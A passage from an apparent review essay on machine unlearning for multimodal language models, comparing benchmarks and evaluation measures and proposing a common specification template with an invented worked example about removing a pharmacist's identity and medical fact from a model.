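The last explanation seems the most likely, given how complete the failure was. In Zeng's tests, the model kept most of its ability to answer questions about hair colour or earrings, which is hard to reconcile with a score of zero on every simple picture test. Scarce retained data is a better explanation for the collapse of gradient difference than for that of SMFA. Running Zeng's unlearned models on MMBench and the Open-MMUnlearning version of SMFA on S-MLLMUn Bench would do much to settle the question.

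### Which scores can tell whether a model learned something?

Chen and colleagues also tested the measures themselves. They adapted the procedure from *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), an earlier framework for text-only models that was also built because researchers were using incompatible code and scores.

The first test is of faithfulness, meaning whether a measure distinguishes models that learned the target facts from models that didn't. Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on six versions of the MLLMU-Bench data at five learning rates. Three versions contained the correct facts about the people to forget, one in the original wording, one in paraphrase and one in longer answers. Of the other three, one left those people out, one gave false facts about them, and one used biographies of other people instead. This produced 15 models that had seen the facts and 15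 that hadn't.

Faithfulness is the chance that a measure gives a randomly chosen model from the first group a higher score for remembering than a randomly chosen model from the second. A perfect measure has a faithfulness of 1, and random scoring has 0.5.

Robustness here concerns the measure, not the model. Suppose a measure has classed a model as having forgotten. Chen and colleagues then store the model's weights at lower precision, which adds no information, and check whether the verdict holds. They also retrain the model on the forgotten material alongside a reference model. If $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{un}}$ are the resulting drops in the forgetting scores of the reference model and the unlearned model, the measure's score for relearning is

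$$\min\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{ref}}}{\Delta_{\text{un}}},\,1\right).$$

If the reference model's score drops by 0.1 and the unlearned model's by 0.2, the result is 0.5. The unlearned model learned the facts twice as fast, so it probably still retained some of them when they were classed as forgotten.

The table shows eight of the thirteen measures. BLEU, like ROUGE-L, compares the wording of an answer with that of the correct answer. The KS test measures the largest gap between the model's score distribution and the reference model's. Min-K% is a membership inference attack based on the least expected words in an answer.

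| Measure | Faithfulness | Lower precision | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.910 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.950 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.964 | 0.921 |
| Truth ratio | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.896 |
| KS test | 0.991 | 0.900 | 0.727 | 0.888 |
| Answer probability | 0.924 | 0.928 | 0.789 | 0.887 |
| Fill-in accuracy | 0.626 | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.766 |
| Min-K% | 0.816 | 0.959 | 0.555 | 0.755 |
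| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.604 | 0.978 | 0.930 | 0.740 |

Fill-in and multiple-choice accuracy, the measures that papers on MLLMU-Bench report most prominently, were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing models trained on the facts from models that weren't. Of the 225 possible pairs with one model of each kind, multiple-choice accuracy ranked about 136 correctly, compared with about 205 for BLEU and 223 for the KS test. The two accuracy measures were highly robust, but that is weak evidence in their favor, because a score that hardly depends on whether a model learned the facts is unlikely to change much when someone compresses the model.

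The KS test's near-perfect faithfulness should be treated with caution because the evaluation favoured it. The test compares each model with one trained only on the retained data, and a third of the models in the second group were trained on exactly that data. Its results were much less convincing in the comparison of methods. The reference model should be at distance zero from itself, but Chen and colleagues list it at 0.150, further away than the model that had unlearned nothing, at 0.140. They may have compared two separately trained reference models. If so, chance alone produces a distance of about 0.150, and every method except gradient ascent is within that distance of the reference.

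The test also requires a reference model, so it can't be used for GEMMU, UNLINK-VL or *MLUBench*. BLEU can be computed without a reference model, but then nobody knows how low the score should be.

How well a measure performs can depend on the model and the data. When Dorna and colleagues tested ROUGE with a small text-only Llama model on TOFU, it scored 0.79 for faithfulness and 0.48 for relearning. Here, ROUGE-L scores 0.964 for relearning. BLEU ranks first for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MLLMU-Bench, but it may not rank first with other models or data.

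The faithfulness test also has a gap, because neither group includes a model that knows the facts and has learned to withhold them. BLEU would give "I don't know" a low score whether the model didn't know or was refusing to answer. In FIUBench, key words in the answers suggested that refusal training had worked, but a membership attack showed that it hadn't. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study of text models in which standard tests also overstated forgetting.

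### What this means for scores in other papers

A fall in multiple-choice accuracy on MLLMU-Bench shows that a model behaves differently, but it is weak evidence that the model has lost what it was taught about someone. If models that never learned about these people score about as well as models that did, most of the fall must come from something else, such as general damage or a tendency to avoid the right option. The reference model in Open-MMUnlearning scored 36.7 per cent on the forget set, so the 11.2 per cent that Ding and colleagues report for CUSE is probably well below what a model would score if it had never learned about these people.

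Multiple-choice accuracy can separate a model from its reference once the model has learned the facts, as it did when Khan and colleagues trained a model harder on a smaller set of the same profiles. The models learned GEMMU's concepts in their original training and knew them well, so its multiple-choice scores should be more informative than MLLMU-Bench's, though they can also fall below chance.

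Papers report different figures even when they use the same benchmark and model. Before any unlearning, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on questions about the people to be forgotten in MLLMU-Bench was 51.7 per cent in the original paper, 45.8 in the tests of visual knowledge distillation and 59.2 in those of CUSE. These gaps are as large as many of the improvements claimed for new methods. They may come from differences in the fine-tuning recipe, the choice of people or how researchers extract an answer from the model's reply. A reader who compares only the scores after unlearning would mistake these existing differences for effects of the unlearning methods.

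Methods with the same name can also differ. Dorna and colleagues found that TOFU and MUSE used different formulations of NPO. Chen and colleagues' version of NPO can include ordinary training on retained data, which the original loss does not. This difference may partly explain why NPO ranked sixth of ten in their comparison but last of nine on both models in GEMMU. In GEMMU, Chew and colleagues also found that changing the learning rate could reverse a ranking.

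Researchers still rely on the weaker measures. *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (November 2026), which studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer, scores final answers by multiple-choice accuracy, fill-in accuracy and ROUGE-L. It also checks whether the forgotten information remains in the reasoning, and penalises a model that replaces the forgotten person with an invented one.

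Single Image Unlearning trains a model to do that. The same reply counts as a success in one paper and a failure in the other, so no conversion could make their scores comparable. Refusals create the same problem when comparing SafeEraser with the privacy tests.

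## What would a common formulation have to specify?

A common formulation would have to specify which replies count as success before anyone measures them. Several papers state the problem in general terms, but none fully specifies which replies count.

*MLUBench* has the shortest statement. In *MLUBench*, an unlearning task $t$ is a pair $(F_t, R_t)$ of information to forget and information to retain. The unlearned model should show no multimodal knowledge of anything in $F_t$ and should treat everything in $R_t$ as the original model did. This fits almost any target, but it doesn't define "no knowledge", and anything outside both sets has no status at all. For a series of tasks, the aim is to minimise

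$$\sum_t \big|\,P(M_t, t) - P(M_{\text{all}}, t)\,\big|,$$

where $P$ is a score for forgetting or for utility, $M_t$ is the model after task $t$ alone, and $M_{\text{all}}$ is the model after all the tasks. A procedure that never changes the model makes every term zero, so doing nothing is a perfect solution. The paper acknowledges that the formula measures stability and not how well a method forgets.

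Sun and colleagues use two quantities for IDUnlearn-Bench. The recoverability of the target person, over every kind of question that might lead to them, should fall, while utility, measured on questions about other people, should stay about the same. Recoverability improves on a single forget score because it covers indirect routes, but the formula doesn't specify how far it should fall or how much utility a developer may give up. R2MU, a method aimed at a model's reasoning, cut Qwen3-VL-4B's recall of the forgotten people's attributes from 98.6 to 12.4 per cent, close to the 10.5 per cent it scored before learning about them. It also cut recall for the retained people from 100 to 9.1 per cent. MMUnlearner left recall at 44.8 per cent for the forgotten people and 93.7 per cent for the retained people, and the definition doesn't determine which result is better. The utility term also doesn't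 protect what the model can see in the target's own photos.

Yoon and colleagues extend the classical definition of unlearning to training examples with any mix of text, images, audio and video. The target is still a model retrained without the forget set. By their account, if the unlearned model can do something the retrained model can't, some influence of the deleted data probably remains. If it fails at something the retrained model can do, the method has gone beyond deletion and is controlling outputs. But they leave others to choose the forget set, how to measure distance from the retrained model, and how much distance to tolerate. The forget set also consists of whole examples, so the definition can't express a request to delete a picture and keep its caption until someone splits the pair.

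The 2026 survey by Sarwar and colleagues also uses retraining as its reference point, and requires an unlearned model to be close to the retrained one in both weights and outputs. It sorts methods by whether they target particular examples or a whole concept, and by where they intervene: in the data, during training, in the network's structure, through direct edits without training, or while the model generates an answer. This classification would help an engineer who can't retrain a model, but it shows little about what each method is meant to achieve. For example, MMUnlearner, which removes recognition of a face, shares a category with methods that disable hidden triggers in image generators. Methods that act during generation don't change the weights, so in general they can't satisfy the survey's definition.

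A formula can easily miss the intended task. For example, the survey describes single-image unlearning as the case where the forget set holds one image-text pair. But the method called Single Image Unlearning aims to stop a model from recognising its target in any photo, and a model retrained without one of Donald Trump's many photos would still recognise him.

### The parts of a specification

No published benchmark uses the specification that follows. It combines requirements that separate experiments have shown to matter. Write a request as

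$$\mathcal{S} = (U, P, K, o, b, s, \tau, a, n),$$

where

- $U$ is the unit to remove: an example, a fact, an attribute, an identity, a concept or a behaviour;
- $P$ is the set of access paths that must close, each with its own group of test questions;
- $K$ is the set of things that must survive, each also with its own group;
- $o$ is the origin of the knowledge, planted or pre-trained, with evidence that the model had it;
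- $b_j$ is the target score for test group $j$, taken from a reference model or from a rule about the desired answer;
- $s_j(M)$ is the score of model $M$ on group $j$, using pictures and wordings that played no part in unlearning;
- $\tau_j$ is the tolerance for that group;
- $a$ is the access that an outside tester has;
- $n$ is the number of requests the developer will handle.

Let $M_i$ be the model after request $i$. Request $r$ succeeds if

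$$|s_j(M_i) - b_j| \le \tau_j \quad \text{for every } j \in P \cup K \text{ and every } i = r, \dots, n.$$

If only one direction matters, such as when a lower disclosure rate is always welcome, the developer can replace the absolute value with a one-sided limit.

A common formulation would have to specify the unit to be forgotten, which can be smaller than a training example or much broader than the examples a developer has. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), which studies text models, splits each answer into unwanted and general words and directs the forgetting at the unwanted ones. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates removing the effect of given examples from removing the whole behaviour or concept they illustrate. These goals coincide only if the forget set contains every training example of that behaviour or concept. Given five photos of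 Tokyo Tower, for example, a developer might want to remove the effect of those photos or the model's knowledge of the tower, and each would need a different reference model.

A common formulation would have to require a separate score for each access path. Liu and colleagues, for example, scored names and photos separately in UNLINK-VL. If the scores are averaged, a path that has closed completely can hide one that is still open.

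A common formulation would have to specify what the model must retain. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes unlearning as asymmetric because the facts to forget are few, while the facts to retain are too many to list. It calls for benchmarks that mark the boundary between the two in detail. When the target is a person, the cases nearest the boundary are other facts about them, the people beside them in photos, people who look like them, and whatever is visible in their pictures. When the target is harmful content, they include the same question asked about a harmless picture.

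**Origin.** Whether the knowledge is planted or pre-trained, the developer should check that the model knew each item in the request. *Confess What You Know* (2026) studied requests that don't match what a text model has memorised. Requests that were too narrow left memorised data behind. Requests that included data the model had never seen damaged the knowledge it should have retained. With a loss averaged over the forget set, the gradient is

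$$g_F = \frac{|L|}{|F|}\,g_L + \frac{|N|}{|F|}\,g_N,$$

where $L$ holds the memorised examples and $N$ the unseen ones. If a developer adds 90 guessed facts about someone to 10 that the model knew, the guesses get nine tenths of the weight. In the paper's gradient-ascent experiment, the unseen part caused most of the damage.

**The target score.** A developer may lack the information to work out even a well-defined reference model. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) considers a developer who has only the trained model and the data to delete. In a toy case, suppose "training" means storing the largest number in a list. The lists {3, 9} and {5, 9} both produce the model 9. After a request to delete the 9, retraining would give 3 for the first list and 5 for the second, and the developer can't tell which is right. A vision-language model stores far more than one number, but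 the same problem can arise if it retains too little about the rest of its training data.

A common formulation would have to specify a measure of forgetting and a tolerance. Patil and colleagues are unusual in giving numerical thresholds. For UnLOK-VQA, they chose training settings that cut the probability of the deleted answer by more than 85 per cent and changed accuracy on random questions by less than 5 per cent. But the first threshold applies to the exact picture and question used for deletion. Refusal training cut that probability by 96.5 per cent, yet a tester who changed both the picture and the wording could still get the deleted answer within 20 attempts in 79 per cent of cases. The tolerance therefore has to apply to pictures and wordings that were not used for deletion.

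A common formulation would have to specify what access the tester has and how many attempts the tester gets. Sun and colleagues assume a tester who can ask questions and supply pictures or documents but can't inspect the model. Patil and colleagues also consider a tester who has the weights, and point out that the tester may be the data's owner checking that the deletion worked. Two guesses always cover a yes-or-no fact, so the target score has to be calculated with the same number of guesses as the test allows.

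**Repeated requests.** *ICU-Bench* (2026) objects that most multimodal benchmarks are static or small and reveal little about long series of requests. If each request may lower the score on retained knowledge by five percentage points relative to the previous model, ten requests can lower it by 50 points without any of them failing. The targets for retained knowledge should therefore come from the original model, or from a reference trained without any of the data deleted so far.

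### Two definitions from one formula

The dispute over whether to forget a person's face alone, or the face and the facts, disappears under the classical definition if the training data divide neatly. Take one person and split the training set $D$ into three parts that don't overlap:

- $V$, pictures of her, each labelled with her name and nothing else;
- $W$, written facts about her, with no pictures;
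- $O$, everything else.

Assume that a model can recognise her only if it trained on $V$ and can state facts about her only if it trained on $W$, and that $O$ is enough for it to learn to describe pictures and answer questions about other people. Let $v$ be 1 if the model can recognise her and $w$ be 1 if it can state facts about her, with each 0 otherwise. It can name her from a photo when $v = 1$ and answer a text question about her when $w = 1$. To answer "What is this person's job?" about her photo, it has to identify her and then recall the fact, so it succeeds only when $v \times w = 1$.

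Now apply the same requirement, $\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D \setminus F})$, to different forget sets.

With $F = V$, the reference model trains on $W \cup O$, so $v = 0$ and $w = 1$. It fails the photo question because $0 \times 1 = 0$, and it passes the text question. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* counts this result as success. The result also satisfies the conditions that Huo and colleagues set for MMUnlearner.

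When $F = V \cup W$, the reference model trains on $O$ alone, so $v = 0$ and $w = 0$. It fails both questions, as MLLMU-Bench requires.

| Forget set | Names her from a photo | Gives her job from a photo | Gives her job from her name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $V$, the pictures | No | No | Yes |
| $V \cup W$, pictures and texts | No | No | No |
| $W$, the texts | Yes | No | No |

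The last row describes a model that can name her but knows nothing else about her, an outcome neither side proposes. Requests to remove a single fact also fit this formulation. If the request were to remove only her illness, $F$ would be the part of $W$ that mentions it.

So both definitions can be cases of dataset-defined deletion that differ on what belongs in $F$, and neither is the correct general meaning of forgetting a person.

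### Where the derivation breaks down

The division fails when a caption describes what someone looks like. Suppose a newspaper caption describes Ilka Brandner, the invented pharmacist from Graz, as having a white streak in her dark hair and a scar above her left eye. The caption is text, so it stays in the data when a developer deletes only her pictures. A model that reads faces well could match the description to a new photo and name her, in which case $v = 1$ even though the model never trained on $V$. The deletion would still have succeeded by Yoon and colleagues' standard.

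Pictures can also contain facts. A photo may show a name badge or a shop sign, and a scanned medical form is both a picture and a text. If the developer deletes every image of Brandner along with its caption, the model may lose facts that appeared nowhere else, which the narrow definition requires it to keep. Deleting only the images avoids that loss but brings back the first problem.

Training the vision encoder and the language model separately causes a different failure. Write $D_E$ for the encoder's data, $D_L$ for the language model's text, and $D_J$ for the data that joins them. Huo and colleagues want to undo only the training on the person's pictures in $D_J$, so their reference model is

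$$\Theta_R = \text{Train}(D_E,\ D_L,\ D_J \setminus F).$$

But the encoder may already have learned Brandner's face from $D_E$, perhaps with her name in the caption. The joined model might then still connect her face to her name after training on other people's photos. Huo and colleagues let their method change the encoder because they recognise that it can store real concepts. Their description of the ideal model should also cover the encoder, with a forget set for each stage of training. In practice, however, the company that receives the request may have only $D_J$, because it took the encoder and the language model from other developers. Benchmarks with invented people can't expose this problem, because the encoder was trained before their faces existed.

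Harmful behaviour breaks the derivation completely. Chen and colleagues built SafeEraser's forget set from LLaVA's own answers and not from its training data, so $F \cap D = \varnothing$, and therefore

$$D \setminus F = D, \qquad \Theta_{D \setminus F} = \Theta_D.$$

If there is no training data to remove, the reference model is just the original model trained again. The original model then already meets the classical definition of unlearning, even though it still gives instructions for building weapons.

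One possible repair is to treat the written answers as a sample of a larger forget set. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) distinguishes a real forget set, the exact passages in the training data, from an ideal one that adds every other statement of the same information. For a person's clinical records, someone might compile a good approximation of the ideal set. For a domain such as biosecurity, nobody can list the members, and the paper accepts retraining without the real set as the most feasible standard. Even if a complete list existed, retraining without everything on it wouldn't produce the refusals that SafeEraser rewards, so the target score for harmful content has to come from a rule.

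### Five tasks in the same terms

The table fills in the specification for the experiments in the MMUnlearner paper and for four benchmarks. VCUBench is the group-photo benchmark that Chen and colleagues built for AUVIC.

| Part | MMUnlearner | MLLMU-Bench | UnLOK-VQA | VCUBench | SafeEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit $U$ | Visual recognition of a person | A person's whole profile | One answer to a question about a picture | Visual recognition of a public figure | Harmful answers to image-question pairs |
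| Paths to close $P$ | Picture questions | Picture and text questions | The original picture and question, with variations of both | Portraits and group photos | Harmful questions about harmful images |
| Must survive $K$ | Textual facts about the person; other people; unrelated visual content | Other invented people; celebrities; general ability | Similar pictures; other questions about the same picture; random questions | Other people, alone or in groups; fluent language | Harmless questions about the same subjects and images; the forget set's questions with harmless images |
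| Origin $o$ | Planted | Planted | Pre-trained | Pre-trained | The model's own answers, of unknown origin |
| Target $b$ | Wrong answers to picture questions, right answers to text questions | The lowest possible score | The lowest possible probability for the old answer | The target's name is absent | No harmful content, preferably a refusal |
| Measure $s$ | Multiple-choice accuracy; word overlap | Accuracy; word overlap; a factual grade | Drop in probability; recovery within 20 attempts | Share of photos without the target's name; share of others still named | Rates of harmful answers, refusals and wrong refusals |
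| Tolerance $\tau$ | None | None | Over 85 per cent drop; under 5 per cent change on random questions | None | None |
| Unseen tests | None in the main comparison | New poses and wordings | New pictures and wordings | Several kinds of photo, with 20 questions each | Held-out harmful pairs |
| Tester $a$ | Asks questions | Asks questions | Asks questions, or has the weights | Asks questions | Asks questions |
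| Requests $n$ | One batch | One batch | One answer at a time | One person at a time | One batch |

None of the five evaluates forgetting by comparison with a reference model, so all of them measure policy-defined removal, regardless of the goal stated in their introductions. Huo and colleagues describe an ideal retrained model but score accuracy without one. Only UnLOK-VQA has tolerances in the table, and Patil and colleagues used them to tune their methods, not to decide whether a deletion passed.

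Of the results in these rows, those of MMUnlearner and VCUBench are the closest to comparable, because both remove a model's ability to recognize a person in pictures. But VCUBench has no text-only questions, so a model that had also lost every fact about the person could still do well on it.

### A request about a photo of two people

Suppose a pharmacy's website has a photo of Ilka Brandner on the left, in a red coat, and her colleague Marta Weiss on the right. Brandner, but not Weiss, writes to a company whose model can name both of them. She wants the model to stop identifying her from photos and to stop telling people that she has epilepsy, which she once mentioned in an interview with a charity. Customers should still be able to type her name and learn that she is a pharmacist.

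The unit $U$ consists of one attribute, Brandner's epilepsy, and the link from her face to her identity. The paths in $P$ start from a photo, from her name, and from her brother Jonas. The things to keep in $K$ are Weiss's identity, the visible content of the photo, Brandner's job when someone gives her name, and recognition of people who look like her. The knowledge in $U$ comes from the original training, so the company first checks that the model has it.

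The company can't retrain, so it sets the targets by rule. No one would guess the name "Ilka Brandner" by chance, so the target for naming her is zero. For her illness, the company asks the original model the same question about people absent from its training data. The model answers "epilepsy" 2 per cent of the time, so the target is 2 per cent. For everything in $K$, the target is the original model's score.

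An outside tester can upload photos and ask questions, with one attempt at each. Every row of the table uses 200 questions, based on photos and wordings that the company kept out of the unlearning. The figures are invented. Each is the percentage of answers that match the description.

| Test | Before | Target | Passes at | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared photo, "Who is on the left?": names Brandner | 92 | 0 | 2 or less | 1 | Pass |
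| Shared photo, "What illness does the woman on the left have?": epilepsy | 78 | 2 | 5 or less | 2 | Pass |
| "What illness does Ilka Brandner have?": epilepsy | 85 | 2 | 5 or less | 4 | Pass |
| "What illness does Jonas Brandner's sister have?": epilepsy | 64 | 2 | 5 or less | 31 | **Fail** |
| Shared photo, "Who is on the right?": names Weiss | 94 | 94 | 89 or more | 71 | **Fail** |
| Shared photo, "What colour is the coat on the left?": red | 97 | 97 | 92 or more | 96 | Pass |
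| "What is Ilka Brandner's job?": pharmacist | 91 | 91 | 86 or more | 88 | Pass |
| Photos of people who look like Brandner: names them correctly | 86 | 86 | 81 or more | 83 | Pass |
| Shared photo, "Who is in this picture?": names Weiss and describes Brandner without naming her | 0 | 100 | 90 or more | 68 | **Fail** |

The company has met the request only if every row passes. Here, it has to close the path through Jonas and restore the model's recognition of Weiss before it can tell Brandner that it has done what she asked.

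Averages would have hidden both problems. Over the first four rows, disclosure fell from about 80 to 9.5 per cent. Over the next four, retention fell only from 92 to 84.5 per cent. VCUBench combines forgetting and retention in a harmonic mean, and with 99 per cent of the shared photos hiding Brandner and 71 per cent naming Weiss, that gives

$$\frac{2 \times 99 \times 71}{99 + 71} \approx 82.7.$$

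This looks respectable for a model that has stopped recognising Weiss in almost a quarter of the photos where it used to.

The last row catches answers such as "Marta Weiss" alone, which name the right person but leave Brandner out of the picture altogether.

The limits depend on the number of questions. If the true rate of "epilepsy" answers were 2 per cent, chance would typically move a result from 200 independent questions by about one point, so a limit of 5 per cent leaves reasonable room. But if the 200 questions are ten about each of 20 photos, they aren't independent, and the real uncertainty would be larger. The company also has to decide how to treat refusals. Declining to discuss Brandner's illness is acceptable if the model does the same for other private people. If it declines only for her, users could infer that there is something to hide. Refusing to state the colour of her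 coat is always a failure.

The request could be impossible to satisfy in this form if it concerned a different fact. If Brandner had asked the model to forget that she lives in Graz but still say that she works at a pharmacy there, a model with no record of her address would still answer "Graz" much of the time. The company would have to base its target on how often the model correctly names the home of people whose workplace it has learned but whose home it hasn't, and that might be 50 per cent or more. If Brandner found that rate unacceptable, she would need the model to refuse to answer or to forget where she works.

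Later requests can change the tests as well as the scores. If Weiss asks for the same treatment a month later, the task of naming her moves from $K$ to $P$, and the target for that task drops from 94 to 0. The right answer to "Who is in this picture?" becomes "two women, one in a red coat." The company also has to rerun Brandner's other tests on the new model against the same limits.

### One definition or a shared template?

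Using retraining equivalence as the single definition would set the same standard for text, pictures and any mixture of them, and nobody could adjust it to make a method look better. Under this definition, the argument over faces and facts is about the choice of data.

But a model could meet that definition and still mention Brandner's epilepsy, and the definition doesn't cover SafeEraser's task. A definition broad enough to include everything would have to be about as loose as the one Chen and colleagues give for safety, which is forgetting harmful knowledge while retaining harmless knowledge, and researchers could all agree to that and still measure different things.

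A template requires less of them. Each paper would fill in the same parts, so readers could see whether two results address the same problem. One paper could fill it in with dataset-defined deletion, taking $b$ from a retrained model, and another with refusal of dangerous requests. This fits the compromise on qualified terms that Yoon and colleagues would accept.

However, a template with nine parts allows an enormous number of combinations. If every group chooses its own, the field will still be fragmented, although the differences will be well documented. Even with a template, a group can choose paths that are easy to close, or a tolerance that its method happens to meet.

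The template is still the better choice, because the tasks differ for reasons that no definition can remove, but it would work best with a few standard versions. One could cover deleting listed data, another removing a person's face, a third withholding chosen facts about a person, and a fourth refusing harmful requests. Within each version, every method would use the same paths, protected groups and tolerances, which researchers would have to set before seeing any results. The three versions that concern people could share most of their questions, since "What is Ilka Brandner's job?" can test either forgetting or retention, depending on which answer the request makes correct.
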